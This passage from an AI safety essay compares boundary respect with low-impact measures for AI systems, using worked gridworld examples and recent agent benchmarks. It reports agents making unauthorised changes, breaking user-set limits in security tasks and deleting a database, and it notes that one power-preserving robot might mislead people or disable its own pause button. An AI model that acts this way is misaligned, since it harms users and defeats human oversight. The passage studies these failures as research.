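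The reversal also depends on counting only her positions. Suppose each state also records whether the vase is broken, and she could break it from inside or outside the room. She can then reach four states in the baseline. Breaking the vase and locking the door each leave her two of them, so both actions score 0.5.

### What a measure of options leaves out

In the storm cases, she ends up in the same room with the same belief, and can still walk out, whether she was honestly warned or drugged. This measure compares only the resulting states, so it must give the warning and the drug the same score unless the drug leaves some other trace.

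Work on the definition of harm suggests a repair. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure how well off a person is instead of what she can reach:

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) · max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y))

Here a is the action taken, y is its outcome, ā is a default action, and U is the person's utility, meaning how good an outcome is for her. The sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default action might have produced. Like relative reachability, the formula counts losses compared with a baseline and ignores gains.

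Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so a measure based only on survival rates would score them the same. But the first harms nobody, while the second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the people it kills would have survived without it.

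They also give a version that counts harm only along chosen causal paths. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the formula above gives no harm. The path-specific version ignores the theft's effect on Eve by keeping her behaviour as it actually was. Eve stole nothing, so in this version Bob would have kept his clubs if Alice had left them alone, and Alice's theft counts as harm.

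Designers could use the same method to separate the drug from the warning, by counting only effects that reach a person without passing through her senses. An impact measure can therefore take account of the path an effect takes. But Richens and colleagues leave the choice of paths to whoever uses the measure, so a designer who excludes the path through the senses has added the boundary by hand.

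Two other cases from Richens and colleagues suggest that no fixed list of paths would work. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to rescue him, shoots him so that he dies without pain. The same causal model describes both cases, yet people tend to judge that Alice harms Bob only in the first. Neither case counts as harm under the plain formula, and both do under the path-specific one. Richens and colleagues conclude that "harm" refers to more than one thing, and that the user has to decide which one they are asking about. Boundary respect doesn't settle this either, because Alice crosses Bob's boundary both times. Presumed consent can't separate the cases, since Bob would also rather lose one dollar than two.

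A measure of the person's options also misses the scan of her thoughts, since she can still go everywhere she could go before. The *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* compares a boundary with the permissions on a computer file. Normally, only she can observe her own experience, which is like read permission, and only she can control her actions, which is like write permission. Reachability concerns what she can do, so it protects only the write permission.

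The case in which she asks the robot to lock the door shows that consent is missing too. The other remaining difference is between prohibiting an action and penalising it. Lagrangian duality, an optimisation technique, can turn a limit into a penalty per unit, and designers might use it to merge the scope and goal that Critch wants to keep apart. If β is 20, the robot loses 10 points for locking her in, so it won't do that to save 3 points but will to save 11.

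Setting β very high removes most of this difference. If no task is worth more than 100 points and β is 250, the penalty for locking her in is 125 points, so the robot never does it on purpose. It would still accept a 1% chance of trapping her, an expected penalty of 1.25 points, to gain 2 points. A strict prohibition would rule this out, but D'Alessandro objected that an AI that refuses every small risk can hardly act, so a usable prohibition also has to tolerate some risk. Critch's limit on what the AI thinks about is harder to express as a penalty on states of the world, because such a penalty doesn't apply to plans the AI considers but never carries out.

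### A reduction that always works

Designers can include every missing feature by making the state a complete history of the world. It would then record how each influence travelled, what people had agreed to, and what the AI had planned. Let n(h) be the number of boundary violations by the AI in history h, and let h′ be the baseline history. The penalty is

d(h; h′) = max(n(h) − n(h′), 0)

This fits the value-difference form, with a single source of value equal to −n. If β is larger than any reward the AI could earn, the AI will never choose an action that is sure to violate a boundary for the sake of its task. So boundary respect is formally a special case of low impact.

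Any other rule would be a special case too. The formula would work equally well if n(h) counted how often the AI had entered a blue room, or how many people it had failed to lock up. Nor does the formula help designers find violations, because they have to define n first, and doing so means resolving every difficulty about consent, confinement and persuasion.

Reducing boundary respect to low impact would be informative if we could use a general quantity, such as reachability, to identify violations without listing them. The person's reachability is enough to do this for the locked door, but the table shows the cases where it fails.

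### Low impact as a boundary around everything else

Low impact can also be treated as a special case of boundary respect. Suppose designers put a boundary around everything outside the task. The robot is then allowed to affect only the box, so it must not break the vase or lock the door. This resembles Critch's idea of scope and matches the "do nothing else" that Naiff and Goel find in the impact literature.

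However, the vase and the walls don't form a living system. They have no senses through which the robot could properly influence them, and nobody can consent on their behalf, so every touch would count as a violation. The robot can't cross a room without moving air and pressing on the floor. Designers would therefore have to allow small effects and forbid large ones, which would require a way to measure the size of an effect.

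Infiltration is a poor measure for this purpose because it doesn't capture irreversibility, which is central to relative reachability. Suppose the robot tosses a hidden coin to decide whether to smash the vase. An observer who sees the coin learns one bit about what will happen to the vase. The observer also learns one bit if the robot tosses the coin to decide whether to slide the vase a centimetre to the left. Undiscounted relative reachability gives a large penalty for smashing the vase and none for sliding it, because the robot can slide it back.

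Critch's discussion of abstraction offers another approach. People plan with a simplified picture of the world, which is useful as long as its predictions are accurate. He considers it a kind of boundary violation for an AI to make those predictions fail, because people can then no longer choose actions for the effects they want. A man who planned to put flowers in the vase tomorrow might therefore have a complaint even if he doesn't own it. But this version protects only people's predictions. A surprise gift would violate it, while smashing the vase after a clear announcement might not, and a vase in an abandoned house would have no protection.

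Attainable utility preservation (AUP) also limits gains in the agent's own power, which a boundary around the rest of the world does not. If the robot cuts itself a master key from its own spare metal and never uses it, it has affected nothing outside itself and restricted nobody's movements. But it can now enter every room, and AUP would penalise that gain if one of the auxiliary goals depended on entering rooms. Political philosophers draw a similar distinction between freedom from interference and freedom from domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere at will. Boundary rules mostly concern interference, while Turner's argument about power is closer to the concern with domination.

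Neither boundary respect nor low impact reduces to the other unless designers add the missing part. The two overlap when an intrusion also destroys options, as killing does.

### Both need a default

Boundary respect could still be more principled in that it leaves designers fewer arbitrary choices. The hardest choice for impact measures is the baseline against which to measure impact. Dalrymple's criterion also requires a baseline, because it compares an act with doing nothing (the no-op), and it requires a model of how people normally live.

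Designers can't avoid the problem by scoring only actual outcomes. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action would leave the person at least as well off on average while causing less harm. They prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on actual outcomes can favour a strictly harmful action after some change in how actions lead to outcomes. This holds even if the AI retrains after the change.

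Consider an AI that manages Alice's $80 investment, which should return about $100 but could return much more or much less. The AI can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. An AI that penalises variation in the return never makes the clever trade and may cancel the investment, because it treats market swings as its own doing. An AI makes the same mistake when it takes sushi off a belt to stop a person from eating it. An AI that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never reduces Alice's expected return.

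Inaction is not always the right baseline for judging harm. Alice doesn't harm Bob by failing to give him a set of golf clubs, but the same behaviour does harm him if she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for them. A doctor whose guidelines require treatment harms a patient by doing nothing, while a bystander with no duty of care only fails to help. Richens and colleagues choose a different default in each case and give no general method for choosing it. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use a default level of well-being instead of a default action, but they also assume that someone has supplied it.

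Lakin thinks boundaries can supply it. He starts from the premise that it is unworkable to rely on forcing people to do things they haven't agreed to. By default, each person controls their own actions and minds their own business, which he calls individual sovereignty. People add to this default through a limited number of agreements. A farmer who can't save someone from a heart attack has done no harm, but a doctor who has agreed to treat the patient has. Lakin extends this to laws that require people to rescue others in danger, arguing that people accept such laws by living in the society.

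This is the best argument that boundaries are more principled, because it explains why the default changes between the two golf-club cases. It also applies to the AI driving on a winding road. Because the AI has agreed to drive, its default is to steer, so it can't excuse spilt coffee by comparing it with a crash.

But the proposal replaces the question of what the default is with questions about agreements. Designers still have to say what safe driving involves. Counting residence as agreement to local laws stretches the idea of agreement, since many people never chose where they live. It also makes whatever the law requires part of the default, however unjust. And when the robot passes the ownerless vase, no one's sovereignty is at stake and no agreement applies, so the proposal doesn't settle what the robot should leave alone.

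### Both need a judgement about values

When Turner presented an early version of AUP, one critic argued that every idea of impact depends on values, fails to prevent some catastrophe, or stops the AI from doing anything useful. The critic imagined a world where people cared enormously about machines never beating them at the board game Go. Building AlphaGo, the program that beat the best players, arguably changed very little in the world, so a measure that ignored values would have allowed it even in the imagined world, where it would have been a catastrophe.

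As an example of a useless impact measure, the critic described a penalty of 2 for every action except doing nothing, in a setting where success is worth at most 1. The AI would never act, yet the penalty met nearly all of the requirements Turner had listed for a good impact measure.

Turner asked whether anything could count as evidence against such a general criticism. He wanted critics to describe a terrible outcome with low objective impact. He had not yet seen an example, but accepted that one might exist. He added that nobody had named a goal that an AUP agent couldn't pursue in some low-impact way. In his view, AUP blocks certain methods of reaching a goal, which is a lesser fault than blocking the goal itself.

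Another participant proposed a case in which AI systems make the world change faster and become more complicated, until people depend on them for everything and no longer choose their own direction. The participant asked in what sense this would involve more objective impact than the work people want from AI. Turner answered that a good measure would limit how much each AI could change the world, and that the limits should still hold when many such AIs interact, which would slow the process down.

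Turner's challenge is fair for sudden catastrophes, since seizing power or killing everyone changes a great deal by almost any measure. It is weaker for gradual loss of control, where people might welcome each step. For lesser harms, the locked door example already shows the second fault. The usual remedy is to weight states by how much people care about them, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest, but this introduces the first fault by making impact depend partly on values.

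Boundaries face the same three possibilities. A definition that ignored values would protect too much. A commenter on the compilation cites a mathematical result by Dalton Sakthivadivel that boundaries of this general kind are ubiquitous in complex systems. If so, the existence of a boundary is very weak evidence that an AI should respect it. Even a tumour might qualify as a living system that maintains itself. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin summarises the plan as first to "locate the important boundaries" and then to protect them. Most of the value judgement lies in deciding which boundaries are important.

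Designers who choose humans as the protected group would still have to decide where a person's boundary lies. The same commenter asks whether an animal's consciousness is located in the brain, in the whole body or beyond it, and the question applies to people too. Designers would also have to judge how large an effect must be to count as a violation. One reader of Lakin's dialogue wondered whether even the carbon dioxide in someone's breath would count.

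The AI may also have a boundary. Critch wants the AI to open that boundary to correction and not to interfere in how people decide whether to correct the system. This is a sensible safety requirement, but it comes from the designers' decision to put human boundaries ahead of the AI's, not from a general principle of respecting agents' boundaries.

These choices resemble long-standing disputes in moral and political philosophy. Boundary rules have much in common with libertarianism, which philosophers have debated at least since Robert Nozick's work in the 1970s. Dalrymple's "night watchman" is named after Nozick's minimal state. Libertarians disagree with their critics about whether property deserves the same protection as a person's body and whether anyone owes help to strangers. An AI that protected boundaries would need an answer to both questions.

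One advantage of boundaries is that they start from a short value judgement, "protect every living person", which most people would accept and anyone can inspect. Weights over every possible state of the world are long and hard to check, and randomly chosen auxiliary goals leave the judgement entirely unstated. Designers who use boundaries must then make the harder decisions about where each person's boundary runs and what that person has agreed to.

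## Can the two be combined?

Each approach covers some harms that the other misses, so designers might want both. They could keep the two separate, penalizing the AI for its impact and also limiting the chance that it violates a boundary. Or they could build a single impact measure that tracks changes in people's abilities instead of the AI's own.

### An impact penalty with a cap on violations

With separate parts, the AI looks for the policy with the highest value of

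E[Σₜ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁))]

among the policies that satisfy

P(boundary violation) ≤ ε

The first expression is the expected total of task reward minus impact penalty. In the second, ε is the highest violation probability that designers will accept.

The locked-door example, with invented rewards, shows what each part contributes. Suppose the robot earns 10 points if it saves time by locking the door or breaking the vase, and 8 if it does neither. Suppose also that β is 10, ε is 1%, the impact measure is relative reachability with a discount of 0.9, and locking the person in counts as a violation.

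| Route | Task reward | Impact penalty | Reward minus penalty | Violates a boundary? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lock the door | 10 | 0.475 | 9.525 | yes |
| Break the vase | 10 | 4.75 | 5.25 | no |
| Do neither | 8 | 0 | 8 | no |

With only the penalty, the robot locks the person in, because that scores highest, at 9.525. With only the cap, it can't lock the door, so it breaks the vase for the full 10 points. With both, it does neither and scores 8.

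The cap also lets designers use a lower β. With the penalty alone, β has to be above 2/0.0475, or about 42, for the robot to leave the door unlocked. Once the cap rules out locking the door, β only has to be high enough to keep the robot from breaking the vase, which means above 2/0.475, or about 4.2. The penalty for an irreversible change as large as breaking the vase is then about 2 points instead of 20.

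This invented example suits the combination unusually well, because each part catches exactly what the other misses and there is a harmless third option. But in general, the combined AI has the false alarms of both parts, so it would be reluctant to make an omelette and would refuse to operate on a willing patient.

A cap on the probability of a violation also has a loophole. The robot could choose at random, locking the door 1% of the time and doing neither otherwise. Its expected score would be 0.01 × 9.525 + 0.99 × 8, or about 8.015, which is better than 8. The chance of a violation would be exactly the 1% that designers allowed for accidents, but any violation would be deliberate.

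Designers can prevent this by applying the cap to each action, so that the robot can never choose one that it expects to violate a boundary. But small risks still accumulate over many actions. If the robot takes 100 actions that each carry an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one violation is about 63%. Designers would probably need one cap for each action and another for the whole task.

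*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018) proposes a stricter constraint, under which an agent may change only the features of its environment that the user has explicitly allowed it to change.

Under this rule, the robot would leave both the vase and the door alone unless someone had said otherwise. The rule needs no β, but the user has to answer a question about every feature that a useful plan might change.

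### Counting other people's abilities

If a tall robot puts a tool on a high shelf, shorter people can no longer reach it. The robot still can, so a measure of its own abilities barely changes. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) use a similar example in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* to argue that an agent should consider what its plan prevents others from doing. They define a goal side effect as a goal that another agent could achieve before the plan but not afterwards. A policy side effect is weaker, because the other agent's existing plan no longer works but a different one might.

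In one of their test problems, Klassen and colleagues compared several ways of planning a robot truck's route to a factory. The truck leaves oil on every square it touches and can clean up to three squares. A beaver wants to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon wants to reach a fountain, but neither can cross oil.

| What the truck's planner minimises | Facts changed | Animals' goals blocked | Planning time |
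| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing beyond the task | 17 | 3 | 0.5 seconds |
| Number of facts changed | 13 | 3 | 20.2 seconds |
| Number of goals blocked | not reported | 1 | 38.0 seconds |

Changing fewer facts didn't help the animals, because the squares that stayed clean were not the ones they needed. In a floor-painting problem, minimising changed facts even blocked a goal that ordinary planning left open. Plans that protected goals blocked none in the other eleven problems, though ordinary planning also blocked none in seven of those. Protecting goals took between 14 and 97 seconds, while ordinary planning took about half a second. Goal protection also covers only the goals that designers list, and the agent may disrupt other goals to protect those.

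Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning. When their agent finishes its task in state s′, it receives an extra reward proportional to

α₂ Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Each V is a value function that someone else might have, giving the reward that person can expect from s′ onwards, and P(V) is its probability. The caring coefficient α₂ sets how much the agent cares about others.

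Alamdari and colleagues tested a version for agents that act at the same time in a gridworld with a workshop. Two agents each had to make a box, and both needed the only key. When α₂, the first agent's concern for the second, was 0, the first agent left with the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second's by 90, so even slight concern (α₂ above 1/90) was enough for the first to return it. When α₂ was above 1, the first agent waited and let the second use the key first, which lowered its own score by another 8 points and raised the second's by 8.

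Too much concern for one person can harm another. In a second example, an agent's shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points if anyone walks through. With a caring coefficient of 1 for the owner, the agent walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer path. The fence protects the owner's boundary by restricting the movements of an agent who never agreed to it.

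Alamdari and colleagues also tried replacing V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so that the agent gets no credit for making anyone better off. In an example where several agents share a doll, an agent using the original formula moves the doll closer to most of the others, but with the new formula it leaves the doll in place because moving it would hurt one of them. This is closer to respecting boundaries, since one person's gain can't offset another's loss.

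### Protecting choice without knowing people's goals

Both methods need information about what other people want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, avoid this by rewarding an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment, roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states that the person could reach. The assistant's reward is

R + c · E

where R covers general aims such as avoiding collisions, E is the person's empowerment and c is its weight.

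In a gridworld test, blocks surrounded a simulated person who wanted to reach a goal, and the assistant could move the blocks. The empowerment assistant freed the person in every trial, and the person reached the goal in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that tried to infer the goal from two correct candidates also succeeded every time, with an average of 2.57 steps. So protecting many options slows the person down when the assistant could have known which one mattered.

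Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft, with help from an automated copilot. People landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training included an approximation of empowerment, and 17% of the time otherwise. After a correction for multiple comparisons, they didn't report significantly more control over the lander with the empowerment-trained copilot. When c, the weight on empowerment, was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a stable craft scores well even if it never lands. A boundary rule would treat the commands as the pilot's own actions and forbid the copilot to override them without her agreement.

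Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count possible goals instead of states and try to protect each person's last remaining choice. They measure a person's power as

W = log₂ X, where X = Σ V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the probability that a person would achieve goal g if she had it, and ζ is 2 in the experiment. A person who can reliably choose between being inside a room and outside it has X = 2 and one bit of power. If a robot locks her in, X falls to 1 and her power falls to zero bits.

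At any given moment, the robot prefers the situation with the smallest sum of 1/X over all people, where X measures a person's power by the options she has. If the robot locks in someone who had two options, leaving her with one, her term rises from 0.5 to 1. Giving one other person more options cannot make up for this if that person already has at least two. Heitzig and Potham present this as protection for a person's last binary choice.

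The protection fails when several people benefit. Suppose locking her in gives three other people four options each instead of two. Each of their terms falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a total drop of 0.75, which outweighs the 0.5 increase in hers. By this formula, the robot should lock her in. Designers who consider that unacceptable could cap boundary violations.

The experiment reversed the locked-door example. A simulated person stood behind a locked door she couldn't open, and the robot was rewarded only for increasing her power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The result is encouraging, but the experiment involved only one person in a small gridworld.

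The four methods capture different parts of boundary respect.

| Method | What it captures | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Klassen and colleagues | leaving others free to pursue their goals and existing plans | goals missing from the list |
| Alamdari and colleagues | losses as the affected people would value them | protection against being outvoted, in the basic formula |
| Du and colleagues | freedom to reach many different states | a person's control over her own actions |
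| Heitzig and Potham | a minimum of choice for each person | protection when many others gain |

None of these methods has a general rule about how an influence reaches someone, so none fully reproduces boundary respect. They account for consent only indirectly, for instance if a person's value function reflects her wish to stay behind a locked door. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, by Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, comes closer to protecting a person's mind with an extension that also treats unintended changes to people's knowledge or beliefs as side effects.

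### When the AI misjudges people

An AI that takes other people's goals into account can harm those people if it gets the goals wrong. In Du's gridworld, the goal-inferring assistant's success rate fell from 100% to 55% when neither of its two candidate goals was the true one. It sometimes put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so it never corrected the mistake.

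Misjudging a person's abilities causes a different error. Du and colleagues describe a robot that operates several doors, one of them too small for the person to fit through. A robot that misjudged her size would count that door as an option and might leave a usable one shut. A robot that assumed everyone could climb stairs would not count blocking a wheelchair ramp as a loss.

The AI also has to compare people. Alamdari and colleagues note that different people's rewards may have very different scales, so someone whose value function contains larger numbers gets more consideration. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by using probabilities, which can't exceed 1. But their robot relies on an estimate of how rational each person is, and will give someone the means to harm herself only if it predicts she won't use them. If it underestimates her rationality, it will withhold choices she could have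 handled.

Some of the robot's incentives are worrying even if its estimates are correct. Heitzig and Potham find that it might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would lead them to coordinate badly. It might also disable a button that destroys it, or even one that pauses it, if it estimates that it is very useful to people. Designers might therefore also need AUP's penalty on gains in the robot's own power.

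The AI may also fail to consider some of the people it affects. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied assistants that help one user while a bystander shares the space. Depending on the assistant's objective and capabilities, helping the user reduced the bystander's power in between 27% and 96% of the gridworlds they generated. An assistant that protects only its user's abilities can therefore do so at other people's expense.

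### Agents that use software tools

The two can be combined more simply in software agents, because designers control which files and tools an agent can use. Access limits act as boundaries, since an agent that can open only one folder can't read the others, even if they would be useful. Reversibility checks, backups and confirmation steps act as impact limits, because they make lasting changes rarer.

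*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes systems of both kinds. Progent gives each tool call only the access it needs, and POLAR blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive. These labels help an agent choose carefully but do not stop it from calling a destructive tool.

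Limits on access and limits on impact cover different failures. Access limits might have kept the OpenAI agent out of the Medicare files, but the Replit agent needed access to the database it deleted. A backup can restore a deleted database, but it can't undo an email that people have already read. Overman and Bayati (2026) extend the AUP penalty to language-model agents, which offers another way to limit impact.

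Several recent benchmarks measure how often agents exceed what a user has authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised. A program then compared the agent's changes with this list, so an agent could complete the task and still fail the check.

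Across 11 models, agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. It was highest when the request was ambiguous, at 38.8%, compared with an average of 8.4% on the other tasks. In one example, a user asked the agent to forward an email and two emails matched the description. The agents often picked one, although their instructions told them to ask.

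About half of the runs with unauthorised changes had an effect outside the user's workspace, such as an email to a customer, which a backup couldn't undo. But SABench mainly tests respect for boundaries. It counts every unauthorised change as a failure, harmful or not, so an extra comment on an internal ticket counts as much as an email to the wrong person.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, compared harmful and harmless violations. They built 286 tasks from 44 real cases and tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in several configurations. The agents did something the user had not authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. For example, an agent asked which emails to delete might delete some itself.

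In 91 matched pairs of tasks, the violation rate was 17.9% when the unauthorised action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all violations in this benchmark, so a limit based only on harmful consequences would miss those violations.

These rates come from tasks designed to tempt the agent, and are probably much higher than the rate in routine office work. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that on ordinary look-up tasks, where the user had not asked for any changes, one type of agent made changes in 9 of 465 tasks and another in 2 of 466.

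Another benchmark, *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), distinguishes four ways an agent can exceed its permission: reading forbidden data, using forbidden tools, widening the task and continuing after the permitted time. Each of its tasks has a permitted solution, so an agent never has to overstep to complete one. The benchmark *OverAct* (2026) compares an agent's actions with the smallest set of tools that the user's words require, but acknowledges that a user may want more than they literally asked for. It also tests a method in which the agent must use the user's request to justify each planned tool call before making it. This resembles Critch's idea of scope, because it checks the plan before the agent acts.

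On 115 SABench tasks, a prompt that made agents ask the user for confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71% for three models, but the share of tasks they completed fell by 13–17 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found violations in 14.0% of the runs in which the agent consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of those in which it didn't. The agents chose when to ask, so this comparison doesn't prove that asking caused the difference.

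### What the combination leaves unsolved

Sometimes no policy satisfies the cap, so the formula has no solution. If a self-driving car's brakes fail on a crowded street, every option, including doing nothing, may carry more than a 1% risk of hitting someone. Designers could have the car choose the option with the lowest probability of a violation, but a bruise and a death would then count equally unless they also weighted violations by severity.

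A penalty handles unavoidable side effects better than an absolute rule does. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of a car whose every route to its destination has puddles. A car penalised for splashing can weigh the splashing against the value of the trip, while a car forbidden to drive through puddles could not make the trip.

Agents often break the rules when they can't finish a task within them. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested agents on computer-security tasks that they could complete only by going outside the limits the user had set. Every agent could have stopped and reported that it had failed, but the estimated violation rate ranged from 13% to 66% across models. The rates would probably be lower if a permitted solution existed. For agents like these, a written instruction is a weak constraint, and an access limit that the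 agent can't change would be safer.

The combined design can make a rescue harder than either part would alone. Suppose a robot sees a child trapped in a hot car. Breaking the window is irreversible, so the penalty counts against it, and the car belongs to someone else, so the cap may forbid it. The child's presumed consent doesn't settle the matter, because the window isn't hers. A measure of other people's abilities does better, since the child loses every option if she dies. But adding a strict cap to that measure blocks the rescue again.

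Combining the approaches also does not prevent harms that both miss, such as familiar advertisements that lead people into bad loans, or an AI that lets people become dependent on it and then stops working. Designers would still need the positive goals that Dalrymple proposes, or some other protection.

Finally, designers must choose two sets of parameters. The impact penalty needs a baseline, a deviation measure and β, while the cap needs a boundary, a rule for consent and ε. Trying eight values of β with eight values of ε gives 64 combinations, even with everything else fixed.

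Testing a strict cap takes many runs because violations should be rare. To be 95% confident that an AI violates boundaries in fewer than one run in a thousand, designers would need about 3,000 independent runs with no violations. They would have to repeat those runs after changing β, because a different penalty can lead the AI to take different routes.
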